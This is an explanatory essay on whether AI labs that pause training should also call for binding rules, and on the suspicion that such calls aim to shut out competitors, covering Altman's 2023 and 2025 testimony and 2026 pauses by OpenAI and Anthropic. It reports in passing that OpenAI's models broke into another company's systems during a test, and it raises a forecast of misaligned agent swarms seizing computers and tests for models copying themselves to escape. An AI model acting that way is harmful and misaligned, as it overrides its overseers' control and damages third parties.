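# Whether an AI Lab That Pauses Should Also Demand Binding Rules, and the Suspicion That It Wants a Moat

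## What a lab that pauses can ask for

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Olson (2026) counts four leading ones in the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. Training such a model takes so much money and computing power that few other firms attempt it. In 2026 some of these labs began to stop or slow parts of their work, saying their safeguards needed time to catch up with their models.

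A lab that pauses can ask nothing of other developers, make a narrow request such as testing by outsiders, or call for binding rules, which are legal requirements that every covered developer must meet whether or not it agrees. If the danger comes from AI development in general, one lab's restraint removes only part of it, and binding rules may be necessary for safety. But the lab competes with the firms that would have to obey those rules, so critics can say that the pause was a bid to shut them out. The lab therefore has to weigh the safety case for demanding binding rules against the risk of losing any credibility the pause might have earned.

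### Pausing, pacing and withholding

A pause is a lab's decision to stop training or releasing more capable models for a time. Pacing is milder, because the lab keeps training but deliberately slows its capability gains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

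Withholding means declining to release a single model that has already been trained. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which had found security flaws that went unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Withholding keeps a model away from customers and criminals, but the lab's own staff can still use it, including to build the next one, so the lab can speed up its work in the meantime. Such internal use is already extensive at Anthropic, which disclosed in June that its Claude models write more than 80% of its internal code.

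There is no clear case so far of a frontier lab halting its training while demanding licences for the whole industry. Two cases come close, in different ways.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it paused because its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and because an upcoming model called Astra showed signs of reaching the level of hacking skill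 that OpenAI classes as critical. The company made almost no requests when it announced the pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the field would have to coordinate on shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI did not publish a fuller proposal for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, until November 30.

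On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also asked for legislation that would require outside testing and let government block the training or deployment of some models, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. This is the closest any lab on record has come to combining a pause with a demand for binding rules, but Amodei would not call it a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic asked for far more than OpenAI, which halted training that was already under way but asked for very little.

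### From silence to licensing

The least a lab can do is pause and tell nobody. It alone loses sales and some of its lead, while its rivals can continue without learning that a competitor saw a reason to stop. Outsiders also have no record of silent pauses, so they can't count them.

A lab can instead announce the pause and make no request. The cost still falls on that lab and its investors, and its rivals still have no legal duty to pause, but others now know about the pause. Some may feel pressure to match it, while others may see a chance to pull ahead. Because of that second possibility, Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing its business to the ones that don't.

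A lab that pauses can also ask for independent testing, in which outside assessors examine a company's models or safety practices and report what they find. This is a narrow request because nobody would need permission to build. Testing takes staff time, requires access to the developer's systems and may delay a release, and somebody has to fund the testers. A voluntary scheme binds only the developers who join, while a testing law requires every covered developer to undergo the test, though not necessarily to pass it. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside a lab, can be voluntary or required by law. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for anyone, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

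A compute threshold reaches further. It is a legal line, set in training computation, above which a rule covers a model or its developer. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication, and lawmakers have drawn such lines at figures like 10^26 FLOP. A legislature has to attach a duty to the threshold, which could be as light as filing a report or as heavy as getting a licence. Lawmakers like to count computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas the model's abilities become clear only afterwards. Only developers above the line have to meet the duty and bear its cost, though smaller ones will too if they grow past it. Amodei's November proposal to block certain models is instead triggered by the capabilities a model has reached, so someone would have to test for those.

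The broadest request is licensing, which requires a developer to get government approval before it trains or releases certain models. Altman asked the US Senate for something like this in 2023. Every covered developer in the country would have to apply and wait for a decision, customers would wait too, and taxpayers or applicants would fund the licensing agency. Foreign developers would avoid these requirements unless the government also restricted the use of their models.

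In practice the steps overlap. By the summer of 2026 the heads of three frontier labs had each published a scheme, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them. Amodei wanted a federal agency modelled on the FAA, the US aviation regulator, with power to block releases from the agency's first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become conditions for entering the market. Altman proposed an international forum that would certify countries and companies. A power to block is slightly weaker than licensing, because a developer may proceed unless the agency acts, whereas under licensing it must wait for approval. For a small firm facing a slow or hostile agency, the difference may matter little. Hassabis's plan would start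 as testing and could become close to licensing without anyone having asked for licences.

One prominent request falls outside this order. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international cooperation on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This would impose no rules now, but it would make it possible to bind everybody later. Fortune found the petition's language careful and slightly vague.

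### How a rule that costs a lab money can still benefit it

In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors from taking a firm's customers. On the moat reading, a lab's pause or call for rules is meant to keep competitors out. Critics often conflate this with regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Capture depends on how the rules turn out, not on what a lab intends, so even a sincere lab could help write rules that end in capture. A cynical lab could also lobby for a moat and fail to get it.

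A large company may lobby for a rule that costs it money because smaller competitors may be unable to afford it. This can happen when the cost is fixed, meaning it stays about the same however much a firm sells. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs every developer $50 million a year in lawyers, security staff and audits. That is 0.5% of revenue for a large lab with $10 billion in sales. For a startup with $100 million in sales and $30 million in profit, it is half of revenue and turns the profit into a $20 million loss. If the startup closes and the large lab picks up its customers, keeping $60 of every $100 they spend as profit, the lab gains $60 million, which is $10 million more than the rule costs it. If three such startups close, the lab is $130 million better off.

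The large lab has spent its $50 million for nothing, though, if the startup's customers move to a free open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or if lawmakers exempt small developers. Some rules also burden the leading firm most, such as a compulsory wait before releasing the most advanced models. The suspicion that a lab wants a moat is therefore strongest when it asks for a certification process that applies to everyone. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff for such a process, and that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

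In a second version of the argument, leading labs benefit even without compliance costs, because if everybody slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Olson reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed to this incentive. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) describes critics who fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. This version applies more to a shared slowdown than to testing, and it hardly applies to a lab that stops alone, since that lab is giving up its lead.

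### Why outsiders have to guess

Outsiders can't work out from this arithmetic why a particular lab acted. They see its announcement, but not most of its internal test results or its executives' discussions. The same announcement could come from a lab that found something alarming, one that was short of computing power anyway, or one that wanted to look responsible before selling shares.

They therefore reason from incentives, which are weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. That is a fair reason for suspicion. But the investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought both that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both can be true, so evidence that a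 lab would profit from a rule does not show that it asked for the rule in order to profit.

A better clue is what the lab gives up. A pause that requires a large sacrifice is harder to explain as a pose, because a lab that only wanted to look careful would choose a smaller one. But outsiders can't easily measure the sacrifice either. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. One day's trading, less than two weeks after a company's stock market debut, could reflect almost anything, but the rise at least fits poorly with the idea that investors saw a heavy sacrifice.

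### Three audiences

A request also reaches several groups at once, and what persuades one may put off another.

Legislators and officials need a proposal they can draft and enforce. A licensing plan gives them one, though it also provokes opposition, while a pause alone gives them nothing to vote on. According to Axios, the Trump administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator, while officials privately admitted that an entirely hands-off approach was untenable. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

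Competitors and open-source developers would have to follow the rules, and their views differ. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf notes, and both praised Hassabis's scheme. Firms of that size can afford compliance. Companies that build on open-weight models are more likely to resist. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese startups, and Olson expects that banning or limiting them might cause many American businesses to revolt. For these firms, a request for outside testing is very different from a request for licences, so a lab that wants their support has reason to keep its request narrow.

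The general public pays no compliance costs directly and learns about the matter mostly from headlines. Amodei's November essay contained both the delay and the proposed legislation. The ABC News headline was about a company delaying its own training over safety concerns. *National Review*, a conservative magazine, used the headline *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), and its writer, Eva Terry, presented him as once more asking the government to impose his own proposals on all frontier companies. Someone who saw only one of these headlines would have learned either that a lab had held itself back or that it wanted to regulate its rivals.

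## How the 2023 calls for licensing were received

Most of the suspicion Amodei faced in 2026 dated from 2023, when OpenAI asked the US government to license the most powerful AI models, including its own. Senators liked the request, but much of Silicon Valley did not.

Altman called for licensing on May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, while under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for challenging the industry's claims, testified alongside him. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

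### The licensing plan

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He wanted safety standards based on tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted independent experts, not just the company or the agency, to check whether a model met the standards.

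Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was milder than his spoken answers, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Registration would have required paperwork from a startup without exposing it to a veto. That option didn't come up when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether these tools should need a licence. Altman said yes, added "We've been calling for this", and agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

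Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for the models of the day. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) loosely defines AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. So OpenAI was asking for a rule that would not have delayed anything it then sold. A lab could want such a rule out of caution, to have it in place before the danger arrived, or out of calculation, because its costs would come later.

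### Not training GPT-5

Senator Josh Hawley brought up an open letter from that spring that asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and he asked Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether he agreed. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not currently training what will be GPT-5" and did not "have plans to do it in the next 6 months". He therefore asked for licensing on the same morning that he said his company had no plans to train its next major model for about as long as the letter demanded.

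This is the closest any lab came in 2023 to pausing while demanding binding rules, but it wasn't very close. Altman described a plan for only one model, without promising to keep to it, and never described a decision to stop. In the same answer he said the letter had the wrong frame, rejected a "calendar-clock pause", and said OpenAI saw no reason not to train a new model. The delay may also have been no sacrifice for OpenAI, which might have had to wait anyway. Altman mentioned twice during the hearing that the company was short of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and said that it would be happier if people used its products less.

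OpenAI had a better claim to restraint in how it released GPT-4. Altman said the company spent more than six months testing the model after it finished training. But OpenAI was withholding a finished model, and it released that model two months before he called for licensing. Altman also told Hawley he expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and would need to pause. Its August 2026 pause was closer to what he described than anything it did in 2023.

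Nobody at the hearing gave Altman credit for the GPT-5 statement. Hawley went straight on to ask whether he was comfortable with existing technology. Senator Cory Booker later said, "Nobody's pausing," and Marcus, who had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem, agreed that a pause wasn't realistic. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, worried that adversaries would move ahead if the United States stopped. It is understandable that they passed over the statement, since Altman himself had not presented it as a sacrifice.

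### Early warnings about capture

The hearing was friendly. Blumenthal thought the companies' willingness to take part was "genuine and authentic". Marcus, who sat next to Altman, said Altman's sincerity was apparent in person in a way that didn't come across on television. But people with no obvious stake in the market repeatedly raised the worry about regulatory capture.

Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Marcus answered that it might appear to act but change nothing, and impose so much burden that "only the big players can do it". Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Blumenthal warned that rules can help big companies get bigger, and that the labs' scientists would "run circles around" an agency without money and expertise of its own.

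Marcus, Hawley and Blumenthal all worried about regulatory capture but drew different conclusions from it. Marcus still wanted a cabinet-level agency and a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new drugs. Hawley preferred to let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Blumenthal wanted any new agency to have proper resources. A person can therefore take capture seriously and still favour binding rules, as long as someone other than the labs has the means to enforce them.

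Two of Altman's answers could have added to the suspicion that he wanted a moat. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new regime, Altman offered to send recommendations. When Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the leading models, Altman saw "benefits and danger", the benefit being that the government would have fewer firms to watch. That is a reasonable safety argument, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which is one of those few companies.

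However, Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, so he stood to gain less from a moat than most chief executives would, though his company and its investors still stood to gain. He also told Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to train frontier models "just because of the resources required". If he believed that cost was already keeping most competitors out, he had less reason to want a law that would do the same.

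IBM was the one company that resisted. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, instead of the technology itself. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Her position suited her employer too, since IBM sold AI to other businesses and had no chatbot for the public.

### A leaked memo supplies a motive

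Twelve days before the hearing, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) published an internal Google document that had leaked onto a public chat server. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, who had circulated it inside the company in early April. Sernau thought Google had been watching the wrong rival and was losing its edge to open-source models, especially LLaMA, a Meta language model that had leaked to the public early that year. He thought OpenAI was just as exposed. Willison (2023) called the leak "something of a bombshell" in *Leaked Google document* on the day it appeared.

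The Google engineer's memo, which said the leading firms had no moat, made the moat charge plausible because it suggested why a lab might want licensing. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the one a lab sells, the lab's technology no longer keeps customers from leaving. A licensing requirement could keep them, because the hobbyists, academics and small firms behind many open-source models would struggle to get a licence. After the memo became public, one of the leading firms asked Congress for such a requirement.

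The memo shows that someone at a leading lab feared open-source competition, but it is weak evidence that Altman wanted licences for that reason. Sernau worked for a competitor and was giving his own opinion. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with him, as did the other researchers they asked. Hassabis later said he believed the memo was real but rejected its conclusions. And if Altman's remark to Graham was accurate, OpenAI had been calling for licensing before the hearing, so the leak can't have prompted the request.

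### "Pulling up the ladder"

The accusation grew louder in the autumn, after President Biden signed an executive order that planned government guidelines for testing and approving AI models. The Washington Post reported in November 2023 that a growing group of investors, software executives and open-source advocates believed Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had embraced regulation to lock in their lead, "pulling up the ladder behind them".

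Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman had led until 2019, based the argument on compliance costs. He warned governments against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained about who was taking part in the discussions. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Post noted had taken huge investments from big technology companies, did not speak for most of the people who had contributed to the industry. His firm sent Biden a letter whose signers included the heads of the AI startups Replit and Mistral. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, also signed it and tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea".

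Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who helped found Google's AI lab, went further than Tan or Casado. He thought that Big Tech's lobbyists could tilt the rules against small companies, and he also denied that the danger was real. He argued that talk of human extinction gave governments cover to regulate, and he regretted not having pushed back on it harder. The case against licensing depends on whether he was right about the danger. If the danger is imaginary, licensing has no safety benefit and is only a barrier to small companies. If it is real, Tan's and Casado's objections become reasons to make compliance cheaper and consult more people, and some form of binding rule could still be justified. Ng's premise was easier to hold in 2023 than after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in 2026, although a break-in is still far from extinction.

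Nearly all of these critics had money at stake. Tan's and Casado's firms profit when startups succeed, the founders who signed the letter ran companies that might have had to obey the rules, and Ng had a venture fund for AI startups. These interests don't show that the critics were wrong or that Altman was insincere. But anyone who discounts Altman's request because it would have helped his company has to discount most of the objections by about as much. Readers can still weigh the arguments themselves, and the concerns of people such as Marcus and Hawley, who feared capture but had no startup to protect.

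Casado objected to a requirement in Biden's order that AI companies report to the government, which he thought would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. The order had created no licensing agency, but by then the suspicion that licensing had provoked in the spring had spread to much milder rules. None of the critics in the Post's story mentioned that OpenAI had put off GPT-5.

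The harshest version of this criticism came in 2024, when Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objected in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed that none of the 22 members of the Department of Homeland Security's AI safety board represented startups, or "little tech". According to a16z, safety was the public argument for regulation, but the true purpose was "to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". The firm's best evidence was a precedent from the 1990s and early 2000s. Microsoft, then dominant in operating systems, repeatedly questioned the security of open-source software such as Linux, its free competitor, and its chief executive called Linux "a cancer".

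The precedent shows that a dominant firm has used security fears against open software before, but not that OpenAI was doing so, and the op-ed offers no direct evidence of motive. The board criticized in the op-ed could only give advice. The firm was open about its own investments, including billions of dollars in companies that sell to the Pentagon.

### Why an exemption for small developers did not help

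Altman had answered the charge of pulling up the ladder before most of these critics made it. He told Welch that the regulatory pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few other companies in the lead, and that the law should avoid a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He told Senator Jon Ossoff that startups, individual researchers and open-source developers with less capable models should be free to continue their work under a different framework. In November OpenAI's spokesperson referred the Post to a tweet in which Altman repeated the point.

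This appears to answer Tan's objection, since a startup below the threshold would never have to apply for a licence. But critics were concerned about startups that succeeded. According to a16z, the requirements would "kick in at the point when an open model becomes a competitive threat".

The details of Altman's proposal support his critics on this point. He told Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computation, but that lawmakers might have to lower it as developers found more efficient algorithms. Such algorithms also help small developers catch up with richer ones, so a lower threshold could require those small developers to get licences. Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which would exempt a startup only until its model could do what the leaders' models did.

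For safety, a capability threshold should apply to developers of every size. A model that can help someone design a new pathogen is equally dangerous whether a large company or a ten-person startup built it, and a permanent exemption for small firms would leave the startup's model unchecked. But applying the threshold to small firms also makes it a barrier to competition, wherever it is set. Public money for small applicants might have reduced this problem. In his written testimony, Altman mentioned "incentives for full compliance" but did not say what they would be or who would receive them.

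Altman was also vague about which models would need a licence. When Ossoff pressed him for capabilities that should trigger one, he said he would prefer to follow up later but offered two on the spot: helping to create novel biological agents, and being able to "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior". The second could easily have covered chatbots already on the market. Marcus had just told the same senators about a study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Yet Altman had assured Hirono that licensing was not for what models could do at the time. He also told Welch that smaller developers would still need "to comply with things", without saying which. Founders could not have worked out from the transcript whether the exemption covered their companies.

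Altman's proposal for an agency that could revoke licences posed a further problem for open-weight developers. Revocation works when a company runs a model on its own computers and can switch it off, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them. Hassabis made this complaint about open-source AI in a remark that a16z quoted. An agency with the same concern might license a model as a paid service but refuse to license it as a free download. Permission to stay small was therefore not much of a concession to developers whose whole method is to give their models away.

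### The reversal of May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, for a hearing about beating China. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous", Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. Two years earlier he had asked for tests that models would have to pass before deployment. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, noted that safety was almost absent this time, though it had come up dozens of times in his 2023 comments.

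Cruz had asked a loaded question about a heavy-handed system on the European model, and Altman did not reject every rule. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He praised voluntary testing by outsiders and thought government technical standards could be helpful but weren't needed. Still, licensing is prior approval, and he made no exception for the most powerful models, the only ones he had wanted to license in 2023. He had gone from about the broadest request a lab can make to about the narrowest. Microsoft moved the same way. In November 2023 it had pointed the Post to testimony in which its president, Brad Smith, backed licensing by an independent government body. Smith now sat beside Altman and warned against pre-approval requirements.

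This does not support the simplest form of the moat reading, that OpenAI wanted licensing in order to keep competitors out. OpenAI had more to protect in 2025 than in 2023, with more than 500 million people using ChatGPT every week and senators worrying publicly about free Chinese models such as DeepSeek. A company that wanted to keep competitors out would normally have asked for licensing again then, but OpenAI told the Senate it would be disastrous.

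Defenders of the moat reading can reply that OpenAI no longer needed licensing to hold off competitors. Altman told the committee that having real users gave a company an advantage that was "not so easy to catch up with", and admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit". With that advantage secured, licensing would mostly have slowed OpenAI's own releases. They could add that asking for it would have been futile with Cruz as chair. Both replies are plausible, but if a lab's request for licences and its later opposition to them both count as signs that it wants a moat, neither is strong evidence of whether it does.

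The reversal counts more heavily against the idea that OpenAI asked for licensing purely because safety required it. Altman had said in 2023 that the need would grow as systems approached AGI. By 2025 the systems were much more capable, so by his own reasoning the case for licences should have been stronger. He gave no safety reason for changing his mind, but talked about competition with China, a risk he had already raised with Welch in 2023, and about having "learned more about how the world works". A sincere person could come to weigh those things differently, although it is awkward that the new weighting matched both the company's interests and the views of the party now in power.

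thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes the guess that Altman was simply doing his best to represent his business and fit in with the mood. This explains both hearings better than a plan to exclude competitors does, since senators wanted to hear about guardrails in 2023 and about winning in 2025. OpenAI had also changed by 2025. Goldman reports that nearly a fifth of its staff worked in sales by then, and that half of those who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer.

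That explanation is less sinister than the moat reading but not much better for trust. Marcus, who had vouched for Altman's sincerity while sitting beside him, criticised the change as an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* and wrote that the question of whether Altman could be trusted now had "a clear answer". By the summer of 2026 Altman had shifted again, towards an international forum that would certify AI companies. Nothing had held him to his 2023 position, because OpenAI had given up nothing to support it and lost nothing obvious by dropping it.

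## The case for demanding rules that bind every developer

Anthropic asked for binding rules in 2026, as OpenAI had in 2023, but by the end of November Amodei could also cite some restraint of his own. The argument for such rules is that the danger comes from the whole industry, so one lab's restraint leaves most of it in place. A lab that holds back is at a competitive disadvantage, so the others won't follow on their own. A lab that believes its own warning should therefore call for a law that binds every developer, including itself.

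### Why one lab's restraint is not enough

Amodei argued in September that it was a mistake to treat the break-in at Hugging Face as OpenAI's failure alone, because similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Nobody can check that forecast yet. But the admission about Anthropic is some evidence of good faith, since a lab that only wanted to embarrass a rival would have left it out.

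The danger that remains when one lab stops depends on which lab it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that five labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 9.6%, and it falls only to about 7.8% if one lab stops completely. But if the leading lab's chance is 6% and the other four have 1% each, the leader can cut the total risk from about 9.7% to 3.9% by stopping. A leading lab can remove a lot of the danger by itself, at least until the others catch up.

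Amodei argues that competitors would catch up with a lab that paused. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that even if most frontier companies took every care, "the defection of one company" could still endanger the public.

The claim that competition punishes restraint is more disputed. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts said no single company can credibly slow down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, disagreed: "It is their company. They could just stop." He was partly right, since OpenAI and Anthropic both later held back some training without waiting for a law. But OpenAI's general halt lasted two weeks and Anthropic planned a six-week delay, so competition seems to have left room for only limited restraint.

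Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good also complicates this step. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", responsible practices attract recruits and customers to a company until its rivals copy them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, the market sometimes rewards restraint, so a lab doesn't always need a law.

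This probably works for practices that require small sacrifices, but not for those that require large ones. When Amodei promised in September to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic, Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, as Reece recorded that day in *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Giving outsiders access takes staff time and sacrifices some secrecy, whereas a lab that gives up months of training could lose its place in the market, and no recruitment advantage is likely to make up for that. The argument for binding everyone is therefore much stronger for a long slowdown than for evaluators.

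A voluntary agreement also needs every frontier developer to join. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman presented three industry proposals for pacing to OpenAI employees in October, and predicted that the company would struggle to get all the frontier developers behind one. Meta had already shown the difficulty in July, when its chief scientist signed a letter about pacing on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for being "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A law would cover a company like Meta whichever view prevailed inside it.

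### Why a lab should not keep quiet

A lab could accept all of this and still say nothing, hoping that a pause without demands would look more sincere. The argument from candour is that the lab would be withholding its view from people who need it. Legislators who see a lab pause and ask for nothing may conclude that it thinks voluntary restraint is enough.

Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn suspicions of self-interest. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's September essay "functions like a moat". The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who stood to benefit most from the rules he wanted. Amodei had expected this criticism, writing that Anthropic had long advocated regulation even when doing so drew accusations of "regulatory capture". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads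 like a Cold War playbook*, he also thinks that public concern about AI is justified, and that openness about real risks is democratic accountability working as it should.

The worse a lab thinks the danger is, the more its candour matters. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building these systems earnestly believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of this above 10% within ten years, according to Trent. If a company employed people who believed this but told the public only that its next model would be a few weeks late, it would be seriously misleading them.

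Still, a lab can be candid without campaigning, by stating its view clearly once and answering questions honestly afterwards. Amodei went further in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and said Anthropic would put substantial money behind its policy proposals, including a draft bill. That may be a good use of the money, but honesty doesn't require it. A candid lab would also have to be open about how the rules could help it. Amodei did say in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant this as reassurance, but it is also the benefit critics suspect the leading labs of wanting.

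Anthropic's earlier behaviour is open to criticism by the same standard. Until 2026 the company mostly asked for lighter measures, such as controls on chip exports and laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible", Amodei wrote in June. A lab that asks for less than it thinks necessary because more seems politically impossible is withholding its view unless it says so at the time.

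He also gave a better reason, which was that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. If a lab doesn't propose a rule because it doesn't yet know which one would work, it isn't hiding anything.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The employees' letter of July 28, 2026 was the broadest attempt to put this reasoning to the US government. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signers included Amodei and two of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported.

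The signers feared that AI systems would speed up their own development "beyond our ability to understand or control" them. The pacing tools they asked the US government to help develop would have to let outsiders check that a slowdown was happening. Otherwise, a lab that slowed down would have to trust its competitors to do the same.

The letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to support it. The letter therefore endorses the first three steps of the argument but not the fourth. It explains why nobody will slow down alone and asks for the means to slow everyone, but does not specify who should use them or when.

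Even this modest request drew the accusation that the companies wanted a moat, which The Next Web describes as unproven and routinely made against such letters. The accusation fits this letter badly, because a shared way of verifying a slowdown would not by itself stop a startup from training anything, though a government might later use it to enforce rules that would. Sinofsky's complaint that the companies could just stop was harder to answer, because some of the signers had the power to do that.

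### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei moved from asking for tools to asking for a slowdown. He said he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI had begun helping to build the next generation of AI since roughly that summer. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment research with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

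Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

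Only the evaluators applied to Anthropic at once. The second step needed Anthropic's competitors and also the government, since Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the big AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The third step depended on foreign governments, above all China's. Most of the slowing was therefore in the parts of the plan that Anthropic couldn't carry out alone, which is what one would expect if the four-step argument were correct, but also if the company preferred to put off slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) took the second view, pointing out that labs had released several more models after agreeing to pace.

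### The five principles of November

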